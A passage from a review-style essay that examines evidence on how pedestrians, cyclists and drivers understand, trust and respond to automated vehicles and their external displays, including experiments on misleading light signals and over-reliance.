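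The riskiest arrangement was a car yielding in the far lane while cars in the near lane, which the pedestrian had to cross first, kept going. Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if their waiting time and their time looking at the near lane were both unusually short compared with trials in which the far-lane cars had no display.

| Message on the yielding car in the far lane | Near-lane cars: no display | Near-lane cars: "Driving" | Near-lane cars: "Stop" |
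|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk" | 53% | 9% | 47% |
| "Braking" | 11% | 7% | 11% |

"Walk" misled about half of the participants unless the near-lane cars displayed "Driving". Oddly, "Stop" on the near-lane cars hardly helped. People may have read it as a description of the car instead of an instruction to themselves, and so thought both lanes were giving way.

These percentages are not collision rates. People waited less when only one lane had displays, even when the message was for them, so the measure probably counts some quick but careful decisions as mistakes. But it seems to capture some real danger. With other factors held constant, people classed as misled had about five times the odds of a close call in the near lane, defined as clearing a car's path less than 1.5 seconds before the car arrived.

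The wording matters because "Walk" is advice about the whole road from a car that controls one lane, whereas "Braking" describes only that car and leaves the pedestrian to work out whether it is safe to cross. Participants found "Walk" and "Stop" more useful and satisfying than the descriptions, even though these messages misled them most often. When only the near-lane cars had displays, the advice also led to shorter waits (7.6 seconds compared with 8.9).

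People who trusted the displays more had more close calls in the near lane, while those who said they understood the displays better had fewer. The questionnaire came after the crossings and covered many other topics, so either result could be a coincidence. But if both are right, researchers shouldn't treat trust as a sign of understanding.

### Stepping out in front of a car that keeps going

Over-trust means trusting a system more than its abilities justify. It can lead to over-reliance, which is acting on that trust, such as stepping into the road because a light on the vehicle came on. In experiments, researchers usually measure over-reliance and infer over-trust from it.

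Studies seem to disagree about whether people rely on a vehicle's message or its motion when the two conflict. Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians*, combined eHMI messages with different driving behaviour and found that pedestrians relied on the vehicle's movement when it contradicted the message. An online study by Lau and colleagues (2022), which Tian, Luo and Tan summarise, found that people may trust the display too much and the motion too little.

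Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, ran an early virtual reality experiment on this question. Eighteen people each encountered a car in 12 trials. A green walking figure on the car's grille meant it would stop, and a yellow hand meant it would not. For nine people, the display was wrong on the ninth trial.

All nine stayed on the kerb. Those who saw the green figure on a car that kept going trusted the motion, and those who saw the yellow hand on a car that stopped trusted the display. They behaved as if both cues had to favour crossing before they would cross. Simply adding the two cues together doesn't explain this very well, because a complete stop should be strong evidence for crossing.

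Holländer and colleagues nevertheless concluded that there is a basis for over-trust. Ratings of safety, trust and confidence fell sharply on the ninth trial and recovered on the tenth, and only two of the 18 people said afterwards that the car had not behaved as expected. But the quick recovery after one error in 12 trials could also reflect a sensible judgement that the display was usually right. Only four or five people saw the dangerous kind of error, and none of them stepped out.

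*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) provides the strongest evidence of over-reliance. Sixty people walked across a virtual road in the Leeds simulator in front of a car that came round a bend at 48 km/h. The consent form told participants that a pulsing white light band meant the car was giving way. Without the light, the car sometimes gave way and sometimes drove on. For half of the participants, the light came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the others a second after.

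The light was right in each of the first 36 trials, and it was on in 18 of them. On trial 37 it came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed and arrived less than three seconds later. Of the 53 people in the main analysis, 19 (36%) were in the road when the car passed. Each person had also done 12 earlier trials in which the car drove on without the light, and in those 636 trials this happened only four times. The car's motion was the same, so the light must have led people into the road.

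With a sample of this size, the true share could be between about a quarter and a half. Participants were also young and knew that the car couldn't hurt them. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had excluded seven people who often walked in front of cars that were not stopping, so recklessness is unlikely to explain the result.

The timing of the light made no difference to this first mistake. When the car passed, 10 of the 28 people in the early-light group were in the road, compared with 9 of the 25 in the late-light group. This is surprising because the early-light group was used to seeing the light before the car braked, so a steady speed would not have alarmed them at first. In the late-light group, the car had always been braking for a second and had slowed by 8 to 11 km/h when the light came on, so a light on a car that had not slowed should have warned them. Either they weren't checking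 the car's speed or they couldn't judge it quickly enough.

Some people stepped out when the light came on, noticed that the car was not slowing, and stepped back. This suggests that they used both cues but responded to the light sooner. A pedestrian can see a light immediately but has to watch a car for a second or more to tell whether it is braking.

It may also explain why the studies seem to disagree. Two-thirds of the people in this experiment did what Dey and colleagues describe and stayed out of the car's way. That description can be correct for pedestrians in general and still leave out a minority large enough to matter for safety.

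Most people became careful after one bad experience. When the light failed again 13 trials later, nobody in the early-light group was in the road as the car passed, but 5 of the 25 in the late-light group were. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that people who saw the light early had time to wait and check the car's motion while still benefiting from the signal. They had predicted the opposite result and say that the finding needs replication.

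### Easy to understand, but wrong

In these experiments, people could find a vehicle easy to understand and still be wrong about what it would do. Q1, the CDB item on ease of understanding, doesn't measure whether they are right. Someone who sees the light and thinks "it's stopping for me" has found the vehicle easy to understand, whether or not it stops.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues asked a similar question after every trial. Ratings of comprehension were high from the start, and higher with the light than without it. Comprehension and trust fell sharply after the false signal, while perceived risk rose to about 8 or 9 out of 10. But participants gave these ratings after the car had passed, when they knew what it had done. Those who stepped out would probably have given a high comprehension rating a second earlier. A rating given after the crossing can therefore reflect their surprise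 but miss the false belief that came before it.

The same problem affects studies in which nothing goes wrong. In the survey by Marcus and colleagues, 84% of respondents said the display made the vehicle's intention easier to understand. They may well be right about how it would feel, but the survey involved no actual vehicle, so it could not test whether the display helped them judge a vehicle's intention correctly.

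To measure correct understanding, researchers need some trials in which the obvious reading is wrong. They can then compare how often people cross when the car is giving way to them with how often they cross when it isn't. A message that improves understanding should widen that gap. The headlights in the experiment by Lee and colleagues raised both figures in about the same proportion, so they increased people's confidence without increasing their accuracy. Most eHMI experiments can't detect whether this has happened, because the message is always true and always meant for the participant.

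### Does over-trust count against the CDB model?

In one sense, the CDB model predicts over-trust. A pedestrian with the wrong mental model thinks the light means that the car is stopping for her, so she predicts that it will stop, feels little danger and steps out. Each stage follows from the one before, even though her initial belief is false. Liu and colleagues allowed for this in 2021 when they predicted that an eHMI would help pedestrians who *correctly* understood how it worked.

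If the model is defended this way, "understanding" in it can only mean what the pedestrian believes. The arrows from understanding to trust and to lower perceived risk would look the same whether those beliefs were true or false. So even if the proposed order is right, a message that people find clearer won't necessarily make them safer.

The late-light group's behaviour is harder for the model to explain. *What Timing for an Automated Vehicle to Make Pedestrians Understand* (2020) added a hazard perception stage to the model, at which this group should have noticed anything unusual. A lit car that had not slowed was unlike anything they had met in 36 trials, yet more than a third of them were in the road anyway. They may never have perceived the car's speed, which would fit the model, but the model has no measure of perception that could confirm this.

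Inference models can explain the mistake even if the pedestrian reasons correctly. After 18 correct signals, a common rule for estimating from a run of successes gives a 95% chance that the next one is correct. With the illustrative values used earlier, crossing is worthwhile if the chance that the car will stop is above 80%. If each glimpse of the car holding its speed is 1.5 times as likely when it isn't stopping, the pedestrian's belief that it will stop falls from 95% to 93%, 89%, 85% and then 79%. She needs four glimpses before she prefers to stay on the kerb, and she may have stepped off it by then. This fits the people who started to cross and turned back.

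"Over-trust" may also be the wrong word, because the participants' trust was reasonable given what they knew. The researchers had told them what the light meant, it had never been wrong, and only the researchers knew that the trust was misplaced.

Teaching participants different meanings for the light would help to separate the explanations. Half could learn that it means "this car is stopping for you", and the other half that it means "this car has detected someone, who may not be you". Both groups would then practise with the same lights and cars before meeting a lit car that doesn't stop. On the CDB account, fewer people in the second group should step out, because they believe the light means something different. If equal numbers stepped out, the light would seem to work as a bare cue, or people would have learned from practice and ignored the lesson.

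Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a display may be meant for someone else. Their experiment suggests why the content of the lesson matters. Participants had learned that a lit car is yielding, and a third of them were in the road because they followed this rule when a lit car did not yield. Lee and colleagues make the related point that explaining an unfamiliar signal can make it influence people as strongly as a familiar one.

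### When is motion enough?

The evidence that people act on a vehicle's motion is strongest when a car approaches at ordinary speed and brakes clearly. In the eye-tracking experiment, people crossed in front of a braking car at about the same time with a driver (8.61 seconds) as without one (8.62 seconds). More than 90% crossed once the car had stopped or nearly stopped. Over 95% said that speed and yielding behaviour were important to their decisions, compared with about 65% for displays. Such answers aren't always reliable, since 68% also said the text label was important, but it had no significant effect on when they crossed.

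Motion is also safer to rely on than any display, because a light can come on by mistake or for someone else, while a car that has stopped in front of a pedestrian cannot hit them unless it starts again. Someone who always waits for the car to stop loses a few seconds but is safe from nearly every false signal in these experiments.

This argument is weaker for slow vehicles. If a wheelchair moving at walking pace starts to brake 1.5 metres before a crossing, after half a second it is only about 10 centimetres behind one that hasn't braked. Once a vehicle has stopped, as the one in the Toyota Stadium car park always did, only a message can show how long it will stay there.

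A car's motion can also be ambiguous at higher speeds, as in the example of the car slowing for the queue. In that case, putting a signal on every braking car made matters worse. It would be better for the AV to signal only when it is stopping for a pedestrian, or to brake early and firmly enough for pedestrians to see the difference. Tian, Luo and Tan's results suggest that a display can make up for some harsh or uneven braking, but using one this way would encourage pedestrians to rely on the display when the car's motion is a reason to doubt it.

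The danger of a false signal also depends heavily on speed. Braking at 3 m/s², a car stops within about 20 centimetres from 4 km/h but needs about 30 metres from 48 km/h. A pedestrian who wrongly trusts a display in a car park will usually be unharmed, but the same mistake could be fatal on a city street, where braking is normally easier to read and a display adds less.

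## Evidence from real streets and from other road users

In the causal tests of the CDB model, participants encountered one slow wheelchair, one person at a time, and most of them were young Asian men. AVs are now common in some cities. According to the journalist John Lorinc, Waymo's robotaxis (driverless taxis) were making almost 300,000 trips a week in California by March 2026, up from 25,000 in 2024. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) reports that Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had passed 17 million rides by November 2025. Few studies have examined the people who cross in front of these vehicles, and those studies have usually recorded how people moved but not how they felt.

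### Twenty minutes in front of a robotaxi

In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) took 33 people to a zebra crossing without traffic lights in China, on a road where commercial robotaxis already ran. For 20 minutes, a Pony AI robotaxi drove past repeatedly among buses, trucks and ordinary cars, while participants crossed as often as they safely could. A light on the robotaxi's roof showed that it was driving itself, and the safety driver in the front seat never intervened. Participants rated their trust in AVs before and after the session.

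Chang and colleagues attribute the rise in trust to the robotaxis' consistently safe behaviour. That is plausible, but no comparison group spent the 20 minutes crossing only in front of ordinary cars, so getting used to the road could also have contributed.

Participants who admitted to careless habits, such as crossing without looking, trusted AVs more. Chang and colleagues suggest that these people had more chances to see the robotaxi brake for them. If so, their trust should have risen more than other people's during the session. The final analysis found no such difference, though a sample of 33 people may have been too small to detect one. If there was no difference, careless pedestrians trusted AVs more from the start, as an attitude model would predict.

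People who felt more comfortable crossing in front of AVs also trusted them more. Each extra point of comfort was associated with 0.69 more points of trust before the session and 0.82 more after it. Chang and colleagues conclude that experience reinforced people's earlier impressions. However, participants rated their comfort only at the end, together with the second trust questionnaire, and answers given at the same time tend to agree more.

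The study can test whether repeated encounters build trust, but not whether understanding comes first, because the questionnaires did not ask whether participants understood the robotaxi. A drone also filmed the crossings and sensors recorded participants' bodily responses, which Chang and colleagues left out of the paper for lack of space. Matching the footage with the responses may provide better evidence by showing whether arousal fell once the robotaxi began to brake, and whether it fell sooner on the last crossing than on the first.

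### Movement without feelings

Cars fitted with self-driving sensors record everyone around them. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched such recordings from six US cities for cases in which a pedestrian and a vehicle were on course to collide within five seconds. They found 411 cases involving the sensor car and 2,404 involving other vehicles, and trained a separate computer model on each set. The simulated pedestrians reacted sooner, crossed more slowly and gave way more often near the sensor car than near other vehicles.

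This looks like caution towards AVs, but there are other explanations. The sensors on the roof may have caught people's attention earlier without worrying them. Pu and colleagues also count the sensor car as an AV whether or not it was driving itself. And because the measurements came from that car's sensors, they were probably more precise for pedestrians in its own path than for those near other vehicles, which could distort a comparison of reaction times. The recordings can test only the last stage of the CDB model, walking.

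Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, used recordings of 137 adults crossing away from junctions in Boston and Singapore to try to predict whether each person, once in the road, would speed up or slow down in the next second. People tended to speed up when the vehicle's image was expanding quickly. They also sped up when the danger was ahead of them and slowed down when it was behind. The predictions were right 58% of the time, whereas always predicting "slow down" would have been right 52% of the time, so these patterns explain little of what people did.

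The looming result is still interesting because it differs from laboratory findings, in which a fast-expanding image seems to discourage people from starting to cross. Someone on the kerb can avoid the danger by waiting, while someone halfway across may be safer if they hurry, so the same perceived risk can lead to opposite actions. The CDB model can represent this only by repeating all its stages every second or so, which seems like too much processing for a crossing that lasts a few seconds.

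On wider roads, pedestrians also have to decide whether to cross all the lanes in one go or one at a time. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) separates this overall strategy from the choice of when to start and from adjustments on the way. People tend to cross in one go in light traffic, but in heavier traffic they often cross lane by lane and wait in between, so they may have to judge a new vehicle while standing in the road.

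### Streets without a kerb

Shared spaces, where no kerbs, markings or signals indicate who goes first, resemble the wheelchair experiments more closely than roads do. Wang, Hespanhol and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space*, analysed video from a small electric car that made 52 drives around a Sydney university campus at about 7 km/h. The car was capable of automation, but a person drove it. They counted 304 interactions in which a pedestrian or a group visibly reacted to the car:

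| Main reaction | Share of interactions |
|---|---|
| Gazed at the car with curiosity | 42% |
| Changed their path | 36% |
| Moved out of the way after standing nearby | 13% |
| Stopped and gave way | 7% |

The count excludes people who ignored the car. Among those who adjusted their movement, most steered around the car and few stopped. A model that ends with a choice between crossing and waiting leaves out this common response. To include it, the CDB model would need a final stage in which people continually adjust their path and speed.

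Street design also affects how people respond. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces* describes how pedestrians accepted shorter gaps in traffic and seemed more at ease after London rebuilt Exhibition Road as a shared space, although drivers may also have changed how they drove.

Li, Feng and Krueger (2026), in *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, studied automated shuttles (small driverless buses) in virtual reality, because shuttles in service drive so slowly and cautiously that critical encounters are rare. Their model predicted where people would walk over the next two seconds, and it did better with eye-gaze data than with head direction alone.

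Gaze therefore helps predict walking, but it doesn't reveal the steps between looking and walking. Li and colleagues give the example of a fast-walking pedestrian, who may feel in danger if she keeps checking the shuttle, or confident if she never looks at it. The experiment can test the link between perception and walking, but testing the CDB order would require asking pedestrians what they thought the shuttle was going to do.

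One observation from real traffic does suggest that understanding matters. Barry Brown and colleagues analysed videos of self-driving cars and described "the halting problem", in which a stopped car might be giving way, waiting for something else or stuck, and the people around it can't always tell which. Once the car is standing still, its motion gives them no further evidence. *Walking with Robots* (2026) reports that researchers have also seen this problem with robots. The CDB model should work best in this situation, but video shows only that people hesitated, not what they believed.

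### Older pedestrians

Age could affect the first stage of the model most. *Street crossing behavior in younger and older pedestrians* compared 18 younger and 18 older people in virtual traffic. The older people crossed less safely and looked more at the ground and less at the far side of the street. According to the paper, older people also decide mainly by a vehicle's distance and not its speed. If so, they would be especially likely to misjudge the car in the earlier example, which is 50 metres away but travelling at 50 km/h.

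Bellet, Laurent and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, asked whether a display could help. Twenty people with an average age of 67 and 20 with an average age of 25 stood on a virtual pavement while an AV stopped for them in eight ways, some abrupt. They rated the safety of each stop from 0 to 100, both as pedestrians and as passengers in the car, and half of them gave the passenger ratings first. Younger people gave similar ratings from both positions, but older people rated the braking as safer from the pavement.

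The display projected a blinking amber crossing onto the road when the AV began to brake, and a green one after it had stopped. With the display, older pedestrians' ratings became similar to those of younger people. Bellet and colleagues conclude that the display helped older people perceive how the car was braking. This fits the CDB model, in which poor perception can lead someone to misjudge the danger. But the trials with the display always came after those without it, and participants didn't cross. They also didn't rate how well they understood the car, so the experiment assumed that understanding shapes the sense of danger and did not test it.

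If the display works as Bellet and colleagues think, better understanding should sometimes make people feel less safe, because they would notice when a car brakes too late. In the wheelchair experiments, better understanding always went with feeling less danger, perhaps because the wheelchair always stopped in the trials that Liu and colleagues analysed.

Older people may not need a different model, though. Ye and colleagues summarise a 2021 virtual reality experiment in Versailles by Dommes and colleagues. The 30 younger and 30 older participants started later and took longer to cross in front of AVs than in front of ordinary cars, but the two age groups were equally receptive to AVs. Worryingly, participants accepted shorter gaps when an AV gave way in the near lane while ordinary cars were still approaching in the far lane. Tran and colleagues note in their review of virtual reality studies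 that older adults found external displays more useful than younger adults did.

### Following someone else across

People often cross with others, and a companion can let them skip several stages of the CDB model. In 8% of the interactions on the Sydney campus, someone warned a friend about the car. The friend could then move aside without having seen the car or predicted what it would do. According to Motamedi and colleagues, pedestrians first judge a vehicle by its movement, and if they want confirmation, they either look for an explicit signal or follow other people.

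*Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 15 people in Spain and 15 in Australia. Participants stood at a virtual zebra crossing with a group of programmed pedestrians while an AV approached. The AV braked gently to a stop, braked hard to a stop, or braked too little and stopped beyond the crossing. The group either waited until the AV had stopped or stepped out when it was still 25 metres away. The AV began to brake only about 7 metres before the crossing, so anyone who stepped out with the group at 25 metres had no braking to interpret.

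Spanish participants entered the road earlier when the group was daring, even if the AV wasn't going to yield. Australians did so only when the AV braked gently. In most conditions, participants also reported afterwards that they had felt less safe with a daring group than with a cautious one. The CDB model can accommodate both findings only if seeing others cross raises the danger that people are willing to accept.

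Participants gave their safety ratings after each crossing, so they may have felt safe until the car got close. The trials with both a daring group and an AV that didn't yield also came last, and by then participants may have grown bolder anyway.

*Does Another Pedestrian Matter?* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) put two real people in the same virtual street, because programmed figures can't respond to the participant. The two stood four metres apart as an AV approached at 15 km/h and gave way. People moved differently when a second person was there. Standing farther from the AV also affected how long a person waited and how they looked at the vehicle, perhaps because they were watching the other pedestrian as well. However, everyone crossed alone 12 times before crossing in pairs, so practice could explain some of the difference between the two conditions.

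Previous studies disagree about whether being with others makes pedestrians take more or fewer risks, according to *Decoding Pedestrian Stress on Urban Streets using Electrodermal Activity Monitoring* (2024). The effect may depend on who the companions are. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) concludes that other pedestrians' behaviour matters more than their presence.

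To add copying to the CDB model, researchers would first need to know why people copy a neighbour. They may treat the neighbour's behaviour as evidence that the AV is giving way, which would make copying a form of comprehension, or they may simply walk when others walk. An experiment could compare a neighbour who has been watching the AV with one who is looking at a phone. People who copy automatically should follow either neighbour, but people who want evidence should follow only the one who was watching.

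### Does the country matter?

In the same experiment, Spanish participants entered the road with the AV farther away than Australians did in six of the nine conditions. Martín Serrano and colleagues attribute this to culture, but 15 people in one city can't represent a country. The two groups also used different headsets, which can affect how far away a virtual car seems.

Martín Serrano and colleagues also cite research in which Japanese pedestrians were half as likely as French ones to be influenced by others when crossing at a red light. If Japanese pedestrians copy others less in general, leaving copying out of the model that Liu and colleagues developed in Japan could cause smaller errors there than in France. But the difference might apply only to breaking rules, in which case it would not extend to unmarked crossings, where there is no red light to obey.

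Results can also differ between similar participants. Ye and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which 200 young people in Ulsan and Seoul crossed a virtual residential junction without traffic lights. Those who perceived more risk took longer to start and then hurried across. The CDB model predicts the late start. In the larger wheelchair study, however, people who felt more danger started slightly sooner once the analysis allowed for other causes. Both samples were young and mostly or entirely Asian, so this difference probably comes from the task, the vehicle or the statistics. No published study seems to have measured understanding, feelings and crossing in the same way in several countries, so whether their order varies with culture remains untested.

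### Cyclists can't wait at the kerb

A pedestrian who is unsure about a vehicle can keep looking from the kerb, but a cyclist has to start responding before she is sure, because at 15 km/h she covers more than eight metres in two seconds of looking. She can slow down, but stopping takes effort and balance.

In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), Berge, de Winter and colleagues had 37 people cycle past a slowly approaching car on a closed path in Delft. On half of the passes, the driver wore a costume that looked like an empty seat. The cyclists weren't told this before their first four passes, and afterwards only 30% mentioned that the driver had been missing. When asked to look for a driver on four more passes, they were right 93% of the time.

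So most cyclists could see whether there was a driver but either didn't check or didn't think it worth mentioning. They glanced at the car repeatedly instead of watching it continuously, looking at the road in front of it when it was far away and at the windscreen when it was close. Berge and colleagues tested perception, and because the cyclists also said they felt safe, the results suggest that cyclists can feel safe without knowing what kind of vehicle they are facing. However, they had little to fear in this study because the car always stopped before reaching the path.

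In the earlier video experiment, Vlakveld and colleagues asked cyclists what they expected a car to do, but the cyclists only had to choose an answer. No cycling study here tests the full CDB order, and a model for cyclists would need to represent continuous steering and braking instead of a single decision.

Comparisons between cyclists and pedestrians are also hard to interpret. *eHMI for All* (2026) put pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in virtual traffic with AVs. Pedestrians were told that one of the vehicles would stop to let them cross, but cyclists and drivers weren't told that an AV would give way. Pedestrians therefore had less to work out, which could partly explain any difference between the groups.

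### Two cars and one gap

Suppose parked cars leave room for only one vehicle along 20 metres of road. An AV and an ordinary car approach from opposite ends, each 30 metres from the narrow stretch and travelling at 30 km/h. At that speed, the ordinary car needs six seconds to get through. If the AV brakes steadily at 1.1 m/s², it reaches the narrow stretch just as the other car leaves. But if the ordinary driver brakes equally hard to be polite, both cars only reach the narrow stretch after six seconds, by which time they have slowed to 6 km/h.

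The driver therefore has to predict both what the AV intends now and how it will respond to her. Markkula and colleagues' inference model includes this kind of reasoning, whereas the CDB model would need an extra stage in which the driver signals, by slowing or moving over, and watches for the AV's response. Michael Rettenmaier and colleagues have studied such bottlenecks in driving simulators. In 2020 they reported that drivers got through faster when the oncoming AV had a display. They later tested whether an AV could communicate through its position in the road, moving to the edge to give way or towards the middle to go first. These studies show that signals help drivers to coordinate, but not whether signals do so by improving understanding first and then trust.

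*Investigating HMIs to Foster Communications between Conventional Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a more suitable design. In virtual reality, drivers approached an intersection where they met an AV that either yielded or insisted on going first. The AV's message appeared on its front, inside the participant's car or not at all. The researchers measured situation awareness, trust, mental workload and gaze, which would let them check whether a message raises trust only among drivers whose situation awareness it also improves.

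Drivers also respond to AVs when there is nothing to negotiate. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews studies in which people followed AVs more closely than they followed human-driven cars. In one, drivers also said they felt more comfortable behind the AV. Comfort might have led them to drive closer, or AVs might drive so smoothly that a shorter gap is enough.

Crash reports also can't establish whether confusion about AVs causes crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Half of these happened while the Waymo was stopped at a sign or a light, where inattention is a more likely cause than confusion about AVs. Only six happened while the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, when the driver behind might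 not have expected it to stop.

### When AVs become routine

Someone who meets AVs every day may stop working out what each one intends. With the earlier illustrative values, a pedestrian should cross if the chance that the car will yield is above 80%. By the rule used for the false light signals, her estimate of that chance reaches 83% after four out of four AVs have yielded to her. She could then step out before a fifth AV has begun to brake. If only seven out of ten had yielded, her estimate would be 67%, and she would still need to watch each car.

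Experience on real streets could make people less cautious around AVs or give them reason to stay cautious. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts that pedestrians and cyclists will learn that AVs always yield and will stop checking, and Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to make a similar argument in 2018. Some anecdotes support this, such as one in Fortune's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024) about a couple on a motorcycle who swerved in front of a driverless cab in central China and forced it to brake. But Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that a Washington Post columnist recorded more than a dozen Waymos in one week failing to stop for him at a marked crossing in San Francisco, which would give him good reason to keep checking.

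If people do stop checking, they may still understand what the vehicle will do. Their mental model may let them predict its behaviour once they recognise it as a Waymo, or they may have become so quick at reading the vehicle that they no longer notice doing it. They may also step out from habit. All three would make people faster, so crossing times alone can't distinguish between them.

A better study would follow the same residents for a year, starting before robotaxis arrive in their city. Participants would wear camera glasses that track their gaze on ordinary walks. After randomly chosen crossings, they would report on their phones either whether the car had been giving way to them or how safe they had felt, but not both. The robotaxi company could supply logs of whether and when the software decided to yield, so researchers could check the pedestrians' answers about yielding. Crossings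 in front of ordinary cars on the same walks would show how much of any change was specific to AVs.

| After months of encounters | Reads each vehicle quickly | Relies on what AVs usually do | Crosses from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the AV before stepping out | Briefly, but nearly always | Long enough to recognise it | Sometimes not at all |
| Steps out | Soon after braking begins | Often before braking begins | Often before braking begins |
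| Says whether the AV was giving way | Correctly, even when it wasn't | Wrongly when it does something unusual | Often can't say |
| After learning that AVs now yield less often | Little change | Waits longer at once | Keeps stepping out for a while |

Researchers could study the last row without staging a dangerous situation. Companies update their driving software, and if an update made a whole fleet yield less readily, researchers could compare how people behaved before and after hearing about it.

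Researchers would also have to keep track of people who stop appearing in the record. Wang and colleagues mention residents of Sion, Switzerland, who said they avoided an automated shuttle there. If uneasy people change their route, the remaining pedestrians will look more trusting each month, even if nobody's trust has changed.
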